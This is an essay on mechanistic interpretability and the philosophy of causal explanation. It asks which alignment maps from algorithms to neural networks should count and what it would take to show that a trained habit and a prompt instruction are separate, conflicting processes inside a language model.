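Philosophers made a version of this argument long before researchers patched activations in transformers. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states as it warms and cools. If we call the first and third of these A and the second and fourth B, then the rock alternates between A and B too. Shagrir discusses this alongside John Searle's similar 1992 claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Both arguments threaten the idea that having a mind consists in running the right program, because they imply that rocks and walls run that program too.

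In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replies that implementing a computation also requires the rule to hold for states and inputs that did not occur. Nothing about the rock ensures that it would have gone from A to B if things had been different. Chalmers also proposes automata whose states have several parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the right causal relations among them. This is close to what constructive abstraction requires.

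Bishop disputes the reply in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defending the weaker claim that over a limited period any open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton. That may matter for theories of consciousness, but it has little force here, because saying that a network contains two processes is a claim about what would happen under interventions. Shagrir's objection is more relevant. Even on accounts like Chalmers's, one system can implement several automata at the same time, much as the small XOR networks fitted several formulas.

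*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Chalmers's requirements defeat Putnam's mapping because it does not specify what would have happened under other conditions. The theorem's maps correctly predict the results of hypothetical swaps, whether of one variable or several at once, so requiring more counterfactuals of the same kind will not exclude them. However, the theorem does not apply to rocks or walls, which do not solve the task. It trivializes only the choice among algorithms that would all give the network's actual answers.

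The paper also considers a more favourable reading: if every network that performs a task has a map for every suitable algorithm, then there is always some way to control the network in terms that people understand, such as "same shape". On an interventionist view, a good explanation provides this kind of control. But people may be unable to work out or carry out the necessary operations, as Sutter and colleagues' failed search for one of the three equality algorithms illustrates. In the construction behind the theorem, whoever builds the map must also already know what the algorithm predicts for each swap. Using that map on the doctor prompt would make the network behave as if it had separate glossary and habit processes, whether or not it had them.

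## Which mappings from algorithm to network should count

Sutter and colleagues proved that if analysts may use any reversible map, a two-process account will fit almost any network that gives the right answers. Anyone who claims that habit and instruction are separate processes therefore has to say which maps are allowed, and justify that choice without assuming that the processes are separate.

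### Whether the theorem is bad news

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, says the theorem "could be taken as a positive finding". It compares the theorem to internal model principles, on which an agent's successful behaviour implies that it has a matching internal structure. People usually welcome those results, and this one guarantees a way to control the network. If we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour, Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that a network with such a map really does implement the algorithm.

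On that view, the doctor network with the single variable S would count as having two processes as soon as someone worked out the right edits. The phrase "two processes" would then no longer distinguish that network from the one with separate variables G and H.

However, they also want explanations to predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and we explain this by saying that she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. She should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she fails, whatever she was using did not represent sameness in general. A map assembled case by case supports no such prediction. They therefore favour maps that tie an algorithm's variables to features the system itself works with,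 and they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks.

### Linear maps

The most common restriction allows only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search (DAS). A layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use a feature that a weighted sum can extract. Linear maps also exclude the construction in the theorem's proof. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable was realised non-linearly.

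Networks do not necessarily store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, recording each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's size. They also cite language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle.

A layer of four neurons shows what a linear map can miss. On every prompt, one neuron is 1 and the others are 0. Which neuron is 1 depends on whether an instruction is present (*r* = 1) and whether a habit is active (*h* = 1). The margin is a weighted sum of the four activations.

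| State | *r* | *h* | Activations | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Habit only | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −4 |
| Instruction only | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 |

The obvious direction for *r* runs from the average state without an instruction to the average state with one. As a vector of length 1, it is *v* = ½(−1, −1, 1, 1). Every state with *r* = 0 has a value of −½ along *v*, and every state with *r* = 1 has a value of ½. Patching *r* = 1 into the habit-only state therefore adds *v* to it, which gives (−½, ½, ½, ½). The margin is then

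½(0 − 4 + 6 − 1) = 0.5.

The two-variable model predicts −1, the margin when both are present, so the patch gets both the margin and the winning answer wrong. If the last margin in the table were 2, the patch would give ½(0 − 4 + 6 + 2) = 2, which is correct.

No other linear patch would do better. Let the margin be *w* · *x*, where *x* is the list of activations and *w* the list of weights. Any linear patch has the form

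*x*(new) = *x*(base) + *P*[*x*(source) − *x*(base)],

where the matrix *P* selects what to copy. If *f*(*x*) stands for *w* · *Px*, the patch changes the margin by *f*(source) − *f*(base). Suppose the patch is exact for *r* with every base and source.

1. If the source and base have the same *r*, the margin must not change, so *f* must be equal for both. The value of *f* therefore depends only on *r*.
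2. Changing *r* from 0 to 1 then changes the margin by the same amount whether *h* is 0 or 1.
3. Because the patch is exact, that amount is the instruction's true effect, which must be the same with and without the habit.

An exact linear patch therefore exists only if the two effects are additive. In the table, the instruction raises the margin by 6 without the habit but by only 3 with it. A slanted patch that adds (0, −1, 0, 1) gives the correct margin of −1 from the habit-only state, but from the "neither" state it gives 3 instead of 6.

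A non-linear map can always separate *r* and *h* here. It converts each state into its pair of values, changes *r*, and looks up the activations for the new pair. For example, changing *r* turns the habit-only state into the "both" state, which has a margin of −1. This would work for any four margins, even random ones, so its success doesn't show how the network combines habit and instruction.

The failure of the linear patch shows that the effects of *r* and *h* on the margin interact, and Woodward allows distinct components to interact. Both variables are still present in the layer, since the third and fourth activations add up to *r*, and the second and fourth add up to *h*. A one-variable account always passes here because a patch along *w* transfers the whole margin. The same holds for any layer just before a linear readout, so tests for two processes must use earlier layers.

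Later non-linear layers can reverse the result. Suppose the next layer computes *r* and *h* from those sums, and the margin is

6*r* − 4*h* − 3 × ReLU(*r* + *h* − 1).

This formula gives the same four margins as the table. The patched activations (−½, ½, ½, ½) now give *r* = 1 and *h* = 1, so the margin is −1, as the two-variable model predicts. The original patch along *v* is now exact for every base and source, although the layer it acts on has not changed.

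### Patches through inactive pathways

Another proposal is to count only features that later layers use in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch can produce the right output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies a number *x* to its output through three neurons with activations (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Only the third transmits *x* to the output.

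Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The activations for these inputs differ along this direction only because of the disconnected neuron, but the patch divides the difference between both neurons. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third neuron would give the same output.

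Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the two-name task that Sutter and colleagues also used. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name comes first, once in the hidden neurons of a feedforward network that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream. They then measured how much of the correct name's logit lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

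| What they patched | Feedforward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The feedforward direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output by itself is removed. Such parts are easy to find because the network projects 3,072 neurons onto 768 outputs, which leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions with no effect on the output. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feedforward network's weights with random numbers.

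They consider a more charitable reading, in which the feedforward network contains two features that both record the position and normally cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely because similar directions should exist in nearly every feedforward network between two components that exchange information about a feature.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions and see them simply as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the toy network, even the third neuron's direction has a disconnected part, and they calculate that without this part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

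That calculation uses a shortened vector, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patches along vectors of length 1. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 restores the output to 5. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their point, which appears to be a mistake.) But the suspect direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network, though it can in a feedforward network with 768 outputs.

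Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The feedforward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own earlier study of the language model Alpaca, IIA was around 85% even in demanding tests. They add that lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half its lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued, in reply to this kind of worry, that three components with such an effect could together change the answer. In a separate experiment on remembered facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that an algorithm that just returns the source's answer would fit such a patch equally well.

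Despite their dispute, neither side treats the feedforward direction as a good account of how GPT-2 tracks the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward network. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises. Patching through a dormant pathway shows that someone could steer the network there, but it is not evidence that a process was already running there.

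This restriction is harder to apply outside feedforward networks. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream that was disconnected from every later attention head. So for the right-hand column of the table, they counted a part as disconnected if three particular heads did not read it. They knew which heads to choose only because earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 does this task.

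### Activations that no prompt produces

The patched state (−½, ½, ½, ½) is also unnatural, since no prompt puts the four-neuron layer into it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching coordinates will almost always produce such states eventually. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Patching avoids this problem only if the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, because every combination of coordinates then already occurs.

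They also compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found a shift each time. Some shifts are harmless, such as a change in a feature's size when later layers use only its sign. Others may activate pathways that the network never normally uses, or change behaviour in situations the experimenter does not test. Whether a shift does harm depends on the claim, since a change that does not affect the final output may still mislead someone about an intermediate layer.

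Requiring natural activations would exclude the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which relies on states that no prompt produces. But it would still admit the non-linear map for the four-neuron layer, because that map turns each natural state into another natural state. It would also reject the linear patch along *v*, even when later layers make that patch exact. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural activations when they train the map. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the shift without making the patches less accurate.

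*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, records the mean and spread of each component's natural activations. It automatically flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the mean in Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations and allows for correlations between neurons. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect of the original difference between the runs, and "pernicious" otherwise.

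The check can miss unnatural states and flag natural ones. If the four states in the example are equally common, each is 1.73 units from the mean. The unnatural patched state is the same distance away, so it passes. The average squared distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so a threshold of 2 would flag most natural activations in a component with hundreds of dimensions. The labels are also crude, because a successful patch is supposed to have a large effect.

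### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A map that captures how a network works should still be useful on inputs that played no part in finding it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such maps can predict when a model will make mistakes. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

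1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, and use DAS to find where it stores a variable of the proposed algorithm.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy the variable's value into runs on several of the ordinary prompts.
3. Check how consistently the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The more consistent they are, the more likely the model is to be right on the new prompt.

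The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained on activations at the prompt's last token.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
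|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object identification, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| An instruction-following task, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of ten such tests, and on average it scored 13.84% higher than earlier methods. On ordinary price prompts, the probe scored higher, 0.955 against 0.907. The probe had apparently learned something true of those prompts that had little to do with how the model compares prices.

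Features with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) were generally better predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. However, some features in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidate features have a similar IIA, analysts should prefer the one that predicts better.

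This is good evidence that causal maps can capture something that holds beyond the prompts used to find them. It is weaker evidence for linear maps in particular, because the study did not try non-linear ones. The study also did not compare rival algorithms for the same task. To test for two processes in the doctor prompt, a researcher could fit a one-variable and a two-variable account to some words, then check which better predicts the margins for other words and differently phrased glossaries.

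Whether a map works on new inputs depends on how much they differ from the inputs used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map for an untrained language model worked on new sentences but failed on new names. Makelov and colleagues tested their feedforward direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and its effect persisted even though the direction acted through a dormant pathway. Requiring a map to work on new inputs can also be too strict. A genuine component may operate only on the word "doctor", so a map for it should not be expected to work for "teacher".

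### Untrained networks and simpler maps

An untrained network is a useful control. If a map achieves the same IIA with random weights as with trained ones, its score is not evidence of anything the network learned. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did about as well on untrained language models as on trained ones, so high scores with those maps are little evidence of what the trained models learned. But equal scores do not show that the trained network lacks the mechanism. Random networks keep nearly all the information in their inputs, so a powerful map may do equally well on both networks even if only the trained one computes the variable.

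Randomising only part of a network allows a more specific comparison. Makelov and colleagues replaced only the feedforward weights in GPT-2, so the rest of the network could still function normally. They showed that the direction's effect did not depend on anything the feedforward network had learned. Analysts can also keep the trained network and assign arbitrary answers to the task. If a map fits those answers as well as the correct ones, it has probably memorised them. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who study probes introduced controls for memorisation, which others have since applied to causal abstraction.

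Another option is to penalise complicated maps, because a simple map leaves more of the computation to the network. Some researchers have plotted probes' accuracy against their complexity, and others have measured how many bits it takes to describe what a probe has learned. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a further reason to value simplicity: people and neural networks both seem to generalise by finding compact descriptions.

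Nobody has established how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, and the answer depends partly on the measure of complexity. A complexity penalty does little in small cases. The non-linear map for the four-neuron layer needs only four entries, so almost any penalty would allow it, whereas a similar table for twenty yes-or-no variables would need more than a million. A penalty can also favour a one-process account merely because it has fewer variables, even though that account makes no predictions about changing habit or instruction separately.

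Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Analysts with reason to think a feature is linear can use only linear maps, while others may have to examine the trade-off between accuracy and map complexity. For habit and instruction, analysts would report how well the one-variable and two-variable accounts predict the effects of the same interventions at several levels of map complexity.

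## What conflict requires beyond two separate processes

Suppose a two-variable account of the doctor prompt predicts the effects of interventions better than a one-variable account, under every alignment map an analyst considers reasonable. This would be good evidence that habit and glossary are separate processes, but it would not show that they conflict. A car's headlights and windscreen wipers, for example, are separate but do not compete over anything.

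Someone who says that a trained association beat an instruction is making a stronger claim. Six conditions are plausible candidates for what it requires:

1. Separate realisers: under an admissible alignment map, each process has its own neurons or coordinates.
2. Independent change: an engineer can change either process without changing the other's rule.
3. An answer of its own: each process would produce its own answer if it worked alone.
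4. Opposition: both processes are active on the same prompt and favour incompatible answers.
5. Relative strength: which answer wins depends on how strong the processes are relative to each other, including when an experimenter changes both at once.
6. Better prediction: a one-process model predicts the results of interventions less well.

The list synthesizes the interventionist literature, mainly the work of Woodward, Cartwright and the researchers who developed causal abstraction. It is not an agreed standard, and there are good reasons to weaken some of its items.

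### Arguments for and against the six conditions

Requiring separate realisers prevents double counting. Without this requirement, an analyst could label one neuron both "habit" and "instruction" and then report a conflict between the two. The weak point is the word "admissible", because researchers disagree about which maps are admissible.

A variable can also have its own realiser and still be a poor choice. Spirtes recounts in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that researchers once thought high cholesterol caused heart attacks, but later found that one kind, LDL, causes them and another, HDL, prevents them. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect unless the kind is specified. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses this case to argue that a variable is suitable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. *But Where Do the Variables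 of My Causal Model Come From?* puts a similar idea in terms of causal abstraction: a variable is a good choice if its effect is the same however the lower-level system realises it.

In the toy account, where the margin is G − H, total activity T = G + H fails this test when T is the only variable. Raising T by 2 raises the margin by 2 if the increase comes from G but lowers it by 2 if it comes from H, so T could not be one side of a conflict, even though it is easy to measure.

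Independent change is the usual mark of distinct components, but conflict also requires two routes to the output. Woodward's example of a simple mechanism is a Rube Goldberg contraption in which turning the handle of a toy cash register turns the page of a book thirteen steps later. Partway through, a falling golf ball pulls a string that releases a toy bus, which hits a rubber ball. Cutting the string would not change what the bus does to the rubber ball if someone pushed the bus by hand. The steps can be changed independently, but they are successive links in one process.

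The requirement of two separate processes may also be too strong. When one routine runs at two positions in the text, the two runs could favour different answers, but they count as separate only if we test for separateness by changing activations.

The idea that each process has its own answer fits Cartwright's account of sciences that work by analysis. These sciences assume that the combined result of several factors breaks down into contributions, each of which is what that factor would produce "on its own". The toy account meets this condition, since G alone would produce "forest" and H alone would produce "hospital".

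However, some processes do not favour any particular answer. A process that carries out the instruction "don't say 'hospital'" might only lower the score of that word, yet it clearly opposes a habit of saying "hospital". It seems better to require only that each process, working alone, would shift the margin in its own direction.

Even this weaker version can be hard to test, because a process may have an effect only in certain surroundings. Cartwright owns a camping torch with a crank that produces light only if the battery is low. Someone who tried the crank with a full battery would wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

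Opposition requires both processes to be active and their outputs to be incompatible, which excludes processes that are idle or that agree. Both requirements are hard to apply. Activity comes in degrees, with no natural threshold, and two processes can conflict over the next token without conflicting over the whole reply. For example, "forest" and "hospital" cannot both be the next token, but a longer reply could give "forest" and add that the usual association is "hospital".

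Relative strength distinguishes competition from cases in which one process alone decides the outcome. It has to be understood in terms of interventions, because ordinary outcomes can hide a conflict completely. Cartwright describes a factor that raises a quantity by one route and lowers it by another, so that the two effects cancel. If the quantity is harmful and the lowering route might weaken, people need to know about both routes, even though changing the factor currently makes no difference. The instruction "don't say 'hospital'" could work like this if mentioning the word raised its score by as much as the prohibition lowered it. An experimenter would discover the conflict only by weakening one of the routes.

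For conflict, it would be enough if strengthening one process never helped the other's answer. The strengths do not have to add up, and they did not in the four-neuron layer from the discussion of maps.

Requiring a two-process model to predict better than a one-process model guards against reading two processes into a network that has one. But almost anything could count as a one-process model, including a list of the results of every intervention tried so far, which would always be right about those interventions. The comparison is fair only between models of similar complexity, or on interventions that nobody used to build them. This condition differs in kind from the other five because it concerns the evidence for a conflict. Two processes can oppose each other, as gravity and friction do, even if nobody has compared models of them.

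### Six hard cases

| Case | Conditions it fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity and friction on a sliding block | None | Conflict |
| A switch that lets only one process run | Opposition, relative strength | Selection |
| Bayes' rule, with prior and likelihood computed separately | None | Conflict |
| Bayes' rule, with both merged in one table | Separate realisers, independent change | One calculation |
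| A lookup table of margins | Separate realisers, independent change | One calculation |
| Two processes that favour the same answer | Opposition, relative strength | Two processes in agreement |

For the two tables, the remaining conditions do not arise, because there are no separate processes to test.

The block must already be sliding, so that the question is whether it speeds up or slows down. On a greased slope, gravity alone speeds it up. On a level surface, gravity doesn't pull it along, and friction alone stops it. On a 30-degree slope, the block speeds up if the coefficient of friction is below 0.58 and slows down if it is above. At 45 degrees the threshold is 1, so a block with a coefficient of 0.8 slows down at 30 degrees but speeds up at 45. Anyone who knows the two rules can predict the result of changing slope and surface together.

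Another network could first check for a glossary entry, then run only the glossary process if there is one and only the habit if there is none. The next table compares this network with the toy account on the doctor prompt.

| Change | Margin with competition (G − H) | Margin with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 17 |
| Habit doubled | −1 | 17 |
| Glossary's contribution halved | −0.5 | 8.5 |
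| Both changes | −9.5 | 8.5 |

Each change makes "hospital" win in the competing network but not in the network with the switch, which can answer "hospital" only if the switch misses the entry. In that case the glossary process never ran, so the habit did not beat it, and strengthening the glossary process would not fix the problem. A person who saw only the wrong answer could not tell whether the glossary process had lost or had never run.

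Cartwright warns that the same measurement procedure can measure different quantities in systems with different mechanisms. In the competing network, replacing "doctor" with "class" while the entry is present raises the margin by 9, which is the habit's strength. In the network with the switch, the same replacement doesn't change the margin, because the habit is switched off when the entry is present. On prompts without an entry, the habit is just as strong as in the competing network.

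The distinction is less clear for a switch that compares G with H and lets only the larger one through. On the doctor prompt, the margin is then 17. Doubling the habit raises H to 18, which is larger than G, so the margin becomes −18. Only one process reaches the output, but their relative strength decides which. The processes therefore conflict before one is selected, and an experimenter who examined only the last layers would miss the conflict.

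Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is the most instructive case. For two possible answers A and B and evidence E, it states that

log [P(A | E) / P(B | E)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which compare how probable the answers were before the evidence. The second is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours A. Suppose "hospital" starts out 100 times as probable as "forest", and the glossary entry is 10,000 times as likely to appear if the writer wants "forest". In natural logarithms, the sum is −4.6 + 9.2 = 4.6, so "forest" ends up 100 times as probable as "hospital".

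The prior alone would favour "hospital", the evidence alone would favour "forest", and the stronger term determines the answer. But both terms belong to one calculation with one purpose, and few people would say that a statistician's prior had fought the data.

The formula does not determine how many processes carry it out. *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* (Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, 2023) discusses the principle of independent mechanisms, which machine-learning researchers use to infer which of two variables is the cause. If X causes Y, then P(X) can change while P(Y | X) stays the same, and vice versa. For example, a disease can become rarer without any change in how often the test for it detects a case. Weinberger and colleagues treat this as a form of modularity in the world. A system that makes predictions about the world need not have the same modularity inside it.

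In one such system, some parts compute the log prior odds from the queried word, other parts compute the log likelihood ratio from the glossary entry, and the output stage adds them. An engineer can change either computation alone, and the system meets all six conditions. A second system stores one joint probability for each combination of answer and evidence, and divides one stored number by another. It gives exactly the same answers. But to halve the prior probability of "hospital" relative to "forest", the engineer has to halve every stored number for "hospital", because no part of the system holds the prior. (If the prior were a fixed number in the first system, it would not be a process either, since it would not carry any input to the output.)

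"The model weighs its prior against the evidence" and "two processes conflict" can therefore both be true of the same network. Conflict in this sense does not imply a malfunction. Someone who finds this sense too permissive could also require the processes to have different purposes, but they would then need a test for purposes, and the block would no longer qualify.

A large lookup table raises a different problem. Suppose a table lists the margin for each pairing of 50 glossary entries with 50 queried words, 2,500 margins in all, and every margin happens to equal one number for the entry minus another for the word. A hundred numbers are then enough to reconstruct the table. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. By that standard, the two-factor pattern in the margins is real.

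Like the smaller table behind the variable S, the table still doesn't contain two processes, because an engineer has to edit 50 separate cells to weaken the habit for "doctor". The pattern may be a trace of two processes that produced the table, such as two programs its author used. The short description shows that the network itself contains two processes only if it covers the results of interventions as well as the ordinary outputs.

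In the last case, the glossary defines "doctor" as "hospital". The glossary and the habit now support the same answer, which leads "forest" by 17 + 9 = 26. Removing the habit leaves a lead of 17, and removing the glossary's contribution leaves 9, so "hospital" stays ahead in all three cases. The same two processes opposed each other when the entry was "forest". Conflict is therefore a relation between two processes on a particular prompt, and the claim that a network "contains a conflict" is incomplete without the prompts on which it arises.

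### Whether the verdict is a fact about the network

A realist can point out that interventions have definite results. If an experimenter replaces certain activations, the margin moves by a certain amount, whatever anyone expected. Weinberger and colleagues accordingly call a system modular if some modular representation of it, at some level of description, correctly predicts the results of interventions. Their example is a pair of coupled springs, which is modular to the degree that someone can alter the rule for one spring without changing the rule for the other. In his own paper, Woodward had treated modularity as a feature of representations, but this definition makes it a feature of the system again.

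For neural networks, this definition is too permissive unless it restricts which representations are allowed, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a suitable representation nearly always exists. Weinberger and colleagues mostly consider physical systems, where physical laws provide some of the restrictions. Forces weaken with distance, for example, and collisions between molecules soon erase the correlations that earlier collisions created. A transformer has no comparable distance between the neurons in a layer. Any independence between its processes comes from its design and training.

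The relativist's best argument comes from Spirtes. Two particles sit on a line at positions 2 and 3. Someone could describe them just as completely with two other variables:

C = 2 × (first position) + (second position)

D = (first position) + 2 × (second position)

Here C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, from 2 to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing only C, from 7 to 4, requires moving both particles, to 0 and 4. Whether an intervention changes one thing or two therefore depends on which variables we use to describe the system.

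One reason Spirtes considers for preferring the positions is that the particles are in different places. Changing C alone would therefore require two simultaneous, coordinated movements, and no signal could travel between the particles fast enough to arrange them reliably. But he doubts that this helps in psychology or economics, where the interesting properties, such as inflation and gross domestic product, do not occupy separate regions. The argument does not help much with neural networks either, since software can overwrite a thousand neurons in a coordinated way as easily as one.

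An analyst can redescribe the doctor prompt in the same way, replacing G and H with the margin M = G − H, which is 8, and the total T = G + H, which is 26. Together M and T contain the same information as G and H. Changing T while holding M fixed is a well-defined intervention, and it has no effect on the answer. Removing the habit changes both M and T to 17. In this description M alone determines the answer, and no other variable opposes it.

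A realist can reply by comparing how edits to the prompt affect the variables in each description. In the description with G and H, deleting the glossary entry changes only G, and replacing "doctor" changes only H. In the description with M and T, each edit changes both variables. The description with G and H therefore needs half as many connections between prompt and variables. A relativist may answer that only people care about having fewer connections, but the network still determines which description has fewer.

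Whether two processes count as separate also depends on how much influence between them one tolerates. If an edit to one process changes the other's contribution by 1.5%, the two are separate for an engineer who tolerates 2% but not for one who tolerates 1%. Weinberger and colleagues think independence can be real despite this dependence. Farming may affect the climate in the long run, but over five years its effect on rainfall is negligible, so a researcher studying crops over that period can treat rainfall as an outside influence. It is a fact about the world that this works at one timescale and might not at another.

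In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues against the claim that interventionism can explain why high-level explanations, such as those of psychology, are sometimes the best ones. She objects that interventionism lacks effective constraints on its variables. If the objection is right, interventionism alone also cannot determine whether G and H are better variables than M and T.

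Woodward responds to the general problem by defending criteria for choosing variables, such as stable relationships and well-defined interventions. These criteria depend on the goal of inquiry, but he denies that they make causal claims subjective. Once researchers have chosen causal explanation as their goal, the system determines which variables serve it. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* instead justifies choices by the limits of the available data, measurements and modelling techniques. These limits probably explain why many researchers use linear maps, which are convenient to search for. Convenience is a reason to start with linear maps, but it doesn't show that the network is organised along linear directions.

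Dennett's position lies between realism and the view that patterns exist only in the observer's mind. His example is an image of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with some random errors. Jones predicts the next dot from the bars alone and accepts a fairly high error rate. Brown has found some order in the errors and uses a more complicated rule that fails less often. Both can make money by betting on their predictions, and Dennett argues that there may be nothing that makes one right and the other wrong.

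He also mentions two people who agree on everything a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which program it is running has no answer. Analysts could disagree about an instruction override in the same way. One may see a process that follows instructions but is sometimes overridden, while another may see a single rule for weighing words that worked as usual.

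This disagreement need not last when the system is a neural network, because analysts can patch internal values for which their accounts predict different results. Dennett's two interpreters can observe only the machine's behaviour. Analysts still have to choose between Jones's kind of description and Brown's. A two-process account that is wrong 5% of the time and a forty-component account that is wrong 1% of the time may both describe real patterns, and which is better depends on what an engineer needs.

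Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist version of Dennett's criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. A system has a pattern to a high degree if a short program can do the interpreting. This would count against maps assembled case by case for thousands of prompts. But the table of 2,500 margins might score too high, because a short program could convert its rows and columns into two sets of numbers.

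A pragmatic approach to explanation can avoid arguing about the word "conflict", but it leaves open whether the network has two parts that can be changed independently. Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, argues that computational explanations of the brain can succeed whether or not the brain "is a computer". Scientists use calculus to model moving bodies without classifying them as "calculizers", and they model traffic jams with equations for fluids. Similarly, researchers could use a model of competing processes without asking whether the network really contains a conflict. But Richmond still expects a good model to capture the causal structure that produces the behaviour, and thinks that background knowledge limits how scientists may map a model onto the brain. If synaptic weights could not store memories, for instance, a model that located memories there would be wrong.

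The most defensible view is that the verdict is a fact about the network relative to three choices: which maps are admissible, which kinds of change count, and how much error is tolerable. Once an analyst makes these choices, the network's responses determine whether the conditions hold. A verdict that holds under many reasonable choices deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single rotation and a large error tolerance.

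### Conflict without wanting

Meeting all six conditions shows that two processes conflict, but it doesn't show that the model wants two things, because the sliding block also meets them and has no wants.

Two separate processes need not conflict, even if they also represent things. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. A neuron that holds G could meet all three criteria. It indicates whether the prompt contains a glossary entry, later layers use this information, and an experimenter could make the neuron indicate an entry that is not there. The neuron would then represent the presence of the entry, which is very different from a desire to obey it.

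On Dennett's account, beliefs and desires belong to the whole system and need not correspond to separate structures inside it. People attribute them because doing so predicts behaviour efficiently. To show that a model wanted to say "hospital", an analyst would need evidence from many situations, rather than a margin on one prompt. For example, the model might find other ways to bring up the word after someone had blocked the obvious one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett opposes, holds that beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. An analyst who agreed with Fodor would care more about internal processes, but would still have to show that one of them was a desire, and not just that it was separate and strong.

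A conflict between processes does not imply that the system as a whole is divided. A chess program can play to win throughout a game while one of its routines raises the score of a queen move and another lowers it.

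## Tests on language models: remembered facts against the prompt

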